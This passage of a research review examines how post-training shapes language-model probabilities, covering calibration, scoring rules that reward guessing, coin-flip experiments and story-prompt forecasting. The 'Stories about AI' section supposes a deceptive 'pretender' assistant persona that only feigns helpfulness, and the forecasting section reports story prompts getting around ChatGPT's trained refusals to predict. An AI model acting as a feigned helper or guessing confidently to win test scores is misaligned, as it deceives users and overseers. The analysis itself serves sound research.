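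This seems to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. But they tested this by stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning, which did not restore diversity. That result is weak evidence about prompts that ask for several different answers.

### Calibration after rewards

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from GPT-4. In 2023 OpenAI published plots of the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues reprint them as an example of a model whose answers were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The plots cover one old model and one type of question, so they do not show how large the effect is in current assistants.

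The reward formula shows why such an effect is likely. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% probability and option B 40% on a large group of questions it cannot tell apart. A is right for 60% of the questions, so the model is calibrated. If a right answer earns one point, A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4. With β at 0.1, the formula raises A's probability to 92%, but A is still right only 60% of the time.

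The share of correct answers under pure sampling rises from 52% to 58%, but the same change makes the model's probabilities overconfident. The logarithmic loss would penalise this overconfidence, whereas a reward for right answers does not.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing always gives the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because developers optimise their models for such tests. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented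 details.

They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The average value of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (their text says 2, apparently a slip) and 9 points for 90%. Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers in a similar way. Stating the threshold lets testers check whether a model abstains at the right times without asking it for a probability.

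The SimpleQA results for the four leading models of 2025 show how much the penalty matters. In the table's last three columns, the number before the arrow is the score per 100 questions when the model gave a single answer, and the number after it is the score when the model abstained if two answers disagreed.

| Model | Abstained | No penalty | 1 point | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | −13 → 34 |
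| GPT-5 | 7% | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | −83 → 0 |
| Grok 4 | 4% | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | −92 → −9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | −53 → −26 |

With even a one-point penalty, abstaining after a disagreement raises every model's score instead of lowering it. Claude ranks last on single answers without a penalty, but the penalty moves it ahead of GPT-5 and Grok. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, so error rates on everyday questions are probably much lower.

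The reward formula suggests that the incentive to guess varies greatly between questions. Rewarding a right answer with 1 and anything else with 0 multiplies the odds of guessing rather than abstaining by exp(p/β), where p is the chance that the guess is right. With β at 0.1, those odds rise 148-fold for a guess with an even chance of being right, but only about 3% for a random guess at a birthday. The incentive is therefore strongest for facts that the model has partly learned. Training could still increase hopeless guesses, because the same parameters handle both kinds of question and the model may learn a general habit of answering. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, the guess with an even chance would earn −1 on average, and its odds would be divided by about 22,000.

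Kalai and colleagues support their case with theory and a survey of tests. They did not compare models trained under different scoring rules, so the share of hallucinations that scoring causes is unknown. Scoring cannot be the only cause, because their pretraining theorem predicts errors even without tests. They also acknowledge that classifying responses as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out other useful responses, such as a hedged answer or a question to the user.

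### The assistant as a character

An assistant answers in a consistent manner even on topics its post-training never covered. According to Anthropic's persona selection model, this happens because a network learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

The mixture formula makes the idea more precise. Suppose that each answer comes from a character s, whose weight before reward training is w(s). Adding up the reward formula over all of a character's answers gives a new weight proportional to

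w(s) × the average of exp(r/β) over the answers of s.

If the network uses one set of characters for all prompts, characters whose answers earn high rewards gain weight on every prompt, including those not in the training. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca, the benefit of training on true answers carried over to other questions, but the gain was uneven, so the result is at most weak support for this idea.

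Selection also probably doesn't explain all of the change. Li and colleagues cite Sil Hamilton and David Mimno (2026), who traced the names, settings and professions that recur in models' stories to preference data rather than the pretraining corpus. Such habits seem to come from post-training itself.

#### Stories about AI

The assistant is an AI system, and the corpus contains many texts about AI, including novels in which a helpful computer turns on its users. Suppose a base model's answers come from a sincere helper 9% of the time, from a machine that only pretends to help 1% of the time, and from other characters 90% of the time. The helper and the pretender give equally good answers in training and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. With β at 0.2, the formula raises the helper's share to 85% and the pretender's to 9%, and lowers the others' to 6%. The ratio of helper to pretender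 is still nine to one because both earned the same reward. That ratio came from the corpus, so more stories about treacherous machines could raise the pretender's share.

In the experiments with realistic false documents, models came to accept the documents' claims, which gives some reason to take this seriously. But Qwen3-8B almost never mistook famous fictions for reality, so a well-known film robot may have little influence on how a model continues a factual conversation about itself. Forum posts and news articles that predict bad behaviour by real AI systems could have more influence, because nothing marks them as fiction.

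Post-training can also separate the two characters if it includes situations where they would act differently. A direct test would be to pretrain otherwise identical networks on corpora with different amounts of text about AI, give them the same post-training, and compare them in situations it did not cover.

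## Why a token probability is not the probability of an event

A language model's probability for the word "heads" can differ from the chance that a coin lands heads, even if its training went perfectly. Wagner and Abend trace the difference to three targets that people often conflate: how often a text continues in a certain way, which answer is best, and how likely an event is. Pretraining teaches the model to match the frequency of continuations, and post-training mostly teaches it to give good answers, so neither directly teaches it to estimate the probability of an event.

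### One coin, three probabilities

The main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A perfect model of the corpus gives "heads" a probability equal to the word's share in similar passages. If people who write about such tosses mention heads 75% of the time, the model's probability is 75%. It would be 60% only if the writers saw and reported every toss, which reporting bias makes unlikely.

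If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who has to guess the result of an unseen toss should always say heads. That guess is right 60% of the time, while saying heads on a random 60% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model trained to answer correctly should therefore give "heads" a probability of 1, and so should a perfect model of a corpus in which people always guess heads.

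Only a statement like "heads has a 60% chance" reports the probability of the event. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, because the output is a set of probabilities instead of a single outcome. A forecaster who wants to be accurate then has no reason to exaggerate. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event has probability p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is

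p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when f = p. For the coin, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for 50% and 0.40 for 100%.

A small change in a prompt can change which probabilities a model should give. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a fitted model should give "are" and "is" probabilities that match how often each follows those words in the corpus. If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the best answer is always the more frequent one. Hu and Levy (2023) expected the two probabilities to be the same and treated the gap between them as a failing of the models. Wagner and Abend argue that we should expect this gap.

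They make the same argument about answers to factual questions. Suppose one model gives a date of birth without qualification and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. Both may give that date every time because neither has a better guess, so the probability of the date does not show how likely it is to be right. On this view, much of what researchers call a loss of calibration after post-training is a category error. The argument convincingly explains why the probabilities are too high, but anyone who reads them as chances of being right is still misled.

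### Different wordings and different opinions

As with the falling glass, a model's probability for a result is split among wordings, such as "heads" and "It landed on heads". To get closer to the probability of the event, researchers add up the probabilities of all the wordings that refer to it. Wagner and Abend call this total the semantic probability. The method works for short answers, but it is unclear where "probably heads" belongs. A long answer may describe dozens of events, so there is no single total to calculate.

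Adding up the probabilities of every wording of a claim still gives only the share of text that makes the claim. Wagner and Abend use a 2022 survey of American adults in which about 80% said that the Earth is round, 10% said that it is flat and 10% were unsure. A model that matched these shares would give one user in ten a fully confident answer that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend would prefer every user to get the answer that most people think the Earth is round, that the evidence supports them and that a minority disagrees.

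The share of people who hold an opinion can also underestimate the probability that it is true. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, even though it typically includes only about 60 of them. If they all rely on the same mistaken article, their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right.

### Asking for a coin toss

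In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 50 prompts like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", rescaled to add up to 1. Every model favoured heads. Some of the models' vocabularies split "tails" into two tokens, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that the word was rare in the text used to build those vocabularies.

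Even when the prompt said how often the coin landed heads, base models generally gave "heads" a probability of about 60 to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Post-trained versions did slightly better, especially for coins that always or never landed heads. In a series of base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger ones did no better.

Examples worked better than descriptions. When the prompt listed earlier flips of the coin, three flips already brought the models' probabilities much closer to the right ones, though even 100 did not close the gap. Gupta and colleagues compared this with Bayesian updating, in which the estimated probability of heads after n flips with k heads is

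(a + k) / (a + b + n).

Here a and b express the starting bias as imaginary heads and tails. With a = 7 and b = 3, for example, the estimate starts at 70%. After 100 real flips with 20 heads it is 27/110, or about 25%.

They then tested sequences in which the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. The Bayesian formula fitted the models' estimates better when it gave older flips less weight. In this version, each new flip multiplies both running counts by a factor γ below 1 and then adds 1 to the count for its outcome, so the total count levels off at 1/(1 − γ). The best fit for Llama 3.1 8B was a γ of 0.88, which is equivalent to counting about eight flips. For its post-trained version it was 0.47, or about two flips. An estimate based on so few flips fluctuates a lot, which may be one reason why 100 examples were not enough.

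#### Valid answers with the wrong probabilities

Post-trained models favour one answer much more strongly. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten requests, such as "Flip a coin", each in a plain version and a version that asked for a fair or random result. They sampled five answers to each version and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. The table shows averages for five of the requests, with the plain version before the arrow and the fair or random version after it.

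| Request | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 100% → 99.9% | 100% → 99.8% |
| Die roll | 16.7% | 96% → 92% | 30% → 59% |
| Playing card | 1.9% | 40% → 13% | 60% → 99.4% |
| Roulette | 2.6% | 13% → 16% | 8% → 20% |
| Shakespeare play | 2.6% | 66% → 20% | 98% → 40% |

Both models answered "heads" to every coin request and "4" to every die request. DeepSeek was almost certain to choose the seven of hearts when asked for a random card. Yet every answer was valid, and both models could state the correct odds in words.

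Wagner and Abend's distinction accounts for these results fairly well. "Heads" is a good response to "Flip a coin", so training that scores one response at a time does not favor a model that says "tails" half the time. The experiment is small, and "Pick a Shakespeare play" is not obviously a request for a random draw. The coin and the die are clearer cases, and GPT-4.1's probabilities for those two were the furthest from the correct ones when the prompt specified a fair result.

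#### Failure to mix

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise. They sent the prompt 100 times, in separate conversations, for each value of p. When p was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only 2% of the time. All eight models they tested almost always answered "0" when p was below 50% and "1" when it was above.

Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the highest setting, had almost no effect. If the 2% had come only from randomly sampling the final answer, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would have increased it to about 12%. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes out reasoning before it answers, so it probably made the choice during that reasoning.

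When the prompt asked for each of two words 50% of the time, Gemini favoured "sun" over "moon" and "human" over "alien", and it tended to choose whichever word came first. When the prompt asked for the first word 49% of the time, Gemini never chose it, even if it had strongly preferred that word at 50%.

Asking for several answers at once brought the average closer to the target. The first answer still followed the old pattern, but later ones compensated for it, so the results were too regular. With ten answers per conversation and a 15% chance of a 1 each time, about 18% of random sets would contain three or more 1s. Most models instead produced exactly one "1" in the large majority of sets, and Qwen 3 produced none in 98.8% of them.

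In one test, based on a real problem from genetics, a fragment of RNA matches two genes equally well. Of the fragments already assigned, 1,000 belong to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. To keep the final totals in proportion, a model should choose A 40% of the time. All five models in the test calculated this percentage correctly but then almost always chose B.

Yang and Zhang suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on questions with one right answer, but they did not compare versions of a model with and without it. The base models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment gave tails a substantial probability, which fits this explanation, though those models were also much smaller. One practical solution is to have the model write a program that draws the random number. Yang and Zhang report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did this correctly when asked, but they do not show the data.

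### Forecasts told as stories

Forecasts raise another difficulty because a corpus contains no reports from after its collection date. Any passage that describes a later year as the past must be fiction, speculation or a mistake. By the mixture formula, a prompt set in the future should therefore give those sources nearly all the weight. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, in informal trials, GPT-3.5 seemed to write from the standpoint of the present even when told to do otherwise. Its authors "weakly believe" that the model treats text about the future as fiction.

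Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, nevertheless found that fiction could improve forecasts. In mid-2023, they asked ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2021, about events of 2022. In the direct prompt, they listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked who was most likely to win. In the story prompt, they asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the actual winner.

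| Award | Winner | Direct prompt | Story prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor | Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Actor | Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress | Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actress | Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture | *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for monthly inflation and unemployment figures. Both models refused every direct request but supplied figures in stories. The inflation figures given by a fictional, unnamed economics professor were mostly wrong. When GPT-4 wrote a speech for Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, its inflation figures varied widely but were centred close to what American consumers had expected in surveys. Adding to the prompt that Russia had invaded Ukraine made the forecasts worse.

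Pham and Cunningham offer two explanations. OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT to avoid predictions, a restriction that asking for a story gets around, or storytelling itself may make the model predict better. They could not separate the two, but their award results give some clues. For Best Actor, only 26 of the 100 direct answers named a single man, and 19 of those named Smith. He was already the model's favourite, so refusals and multiple answers account for much of the difference. They do not explain the Best Actress result, since Chastain came first in the stories but was behind two other nominees in the direct answers, with 13 of the 59 that named one woman.

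GPT-4's training data could also have included text written after its official cutoff. To check, Pham and Cunningham asked the model about lottery numbers, college basketball results and the highest-grossing films of early 2022, and it failed on all of them. This makes it unlikely that the data covered later events in general. A few texts about such a famous ceremony could still have been included, though the poor result for *CODA* is some evidence against that.

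The percentages are easy to misread as probabilities of winning. Each scene has to end with one name, so 97% is the share of scenes in which the model wrote that Smith won. A hundred scenes about the same award count as only one forecast, so the table contains five forecasts.

#### Newer tests

A larger test, Lu's (2025) *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found the opposite. It gave 12 models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after their training data ended. Each model received summaries of recent news and gave five forecasts per question. A direct prompt asked for a probability, while a story prompt asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the question. The story prompt stressed that the two are never wrong, because otherwise the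 scripts sometimes had them lamenting a failed forecast. The table gives Brier scores for five of the models on the main set of 334 questions, where always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Model | Direct prompt | Story prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

The story made 11 of the 12 models worse on the main set and 10 of them worse on the other 130 questions. Refusals were rare here, except on nine questions about China and Taiwan that the DeepSeek models did not answer. This suggests that the benefit in 2023 came largely from avoiding refusals. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the models, the questions and the supply of news.

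Milder changes to a prompt seem to matter less. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested prompts that, for example, asked models to start from base rates or work through hypothetical scenarios. None changed accuracy significantly after a correction for the number of tests. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news improved forecasts on some subjects and harmed them on others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events. GPT-4's worse forecasts after the news about Ukraine may be an early example.

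### Ranking answers by confidence

Many researchers still use token probabilities as a measure of confidence, and Wagner and Abend's argument does not rule out every such use. A probability can have the wrong value and still help rank answers correctly. In the earlier example of the reward formula, training raised the probability of an option with a 60% chance of being right to about 92%. The same settings would raise the probability of an option with a 90% chance of being right to about 99.996%. Both figures are too high, but the answers with the lower probability are still the ones to check first.

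A user who has enough questions with known answers could also measure how often answers at each probability level are right. If answers with a probability of about 92% are right 60% of the time, the user can read 92% as 60% on similar questions. However, real training is not guaranteed to preserve the order. Wagner and Abend point out that training for the best response fixes only which option should come first, not the probabilities of the rest. The method also fails for chance events, because GPT-4.1 gives "heads" 99.9%, which would rank a coin toss among its safest answers.

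#### Agreement between repeated answers

Some developers do not reveal token probabilities, but a user can estimate them by asking the same question many times. For one-word answers, the share of samples that give an answer estimates its probability. If the true probability is 60%, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Repeated sampling also lets a user count different wordings of an answer together, and it takes account of any reasoning the model writes before answering.

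Even two samples can be informative. In a test by Kalai and colleagues on SimpleQA, each model answered short factual questions twice and judged whether its answers agreed. The results imply the following approximate shares of first answers that were correct.

| Model | Right when the answers agreed | Right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 19% |
| Grok 4 | 71% | 29% |
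| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 23% |

Agreement therefore separates good answers from bad ones quite well on obscure facts, but it is far from proof, since more than a third of the answers Claude repeated were wrong. It also fails to catch popular misconceptions, and it doesn't work for chance events. For example, GPT-4.1 answered "heads" ten times out of ten when asked about coin tosses.

#### Stated probabilities

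Of these measures, only a stated probability can correctly give a coin's chance of landing heads, and it is the natural choice for elections, prices and other uncertain events. But the model generates it as text, so it can be wrong like any other answer. According to Wagner and Abend, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and Tian and colleagues (2023) found that they are still better calibrated than token probabilities.

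In Lu's forecasts, 11 of the 12 models beat a constant answer of 50% when prompted directly, but most were overconfident about events they rated as likely. Qwen3-32B gave probabilities near 100% to events that happened about half the time. The story prompt made the Claude models underconfident, and they gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

Lu's results do not clearly show whether human experts or o3 forecast better. Lu concludes that the experts remain far better, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.135 for o3, but the 0.0225 is the experts' median score across questions, while o3's figure appears to be a mean. The experts' mean was 0.157, on a smaller set of questions.

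Wagner and Abend accept that current models may state probabilities inaccurately, but consider this easier to correct than a bias in token probabilities. Developers can reward a model for stating accurate probabilities during ordinary post-training, whereas removing a preference for the word "heads" would mean changing the training data or the loss. For complicated questions, they suggest that a model could build an explicit statistical model in its reasoning and calculate the probability from it. Stating probabilities becomes impractical for long outputs such as stories, because the possible texts are far too many to list.
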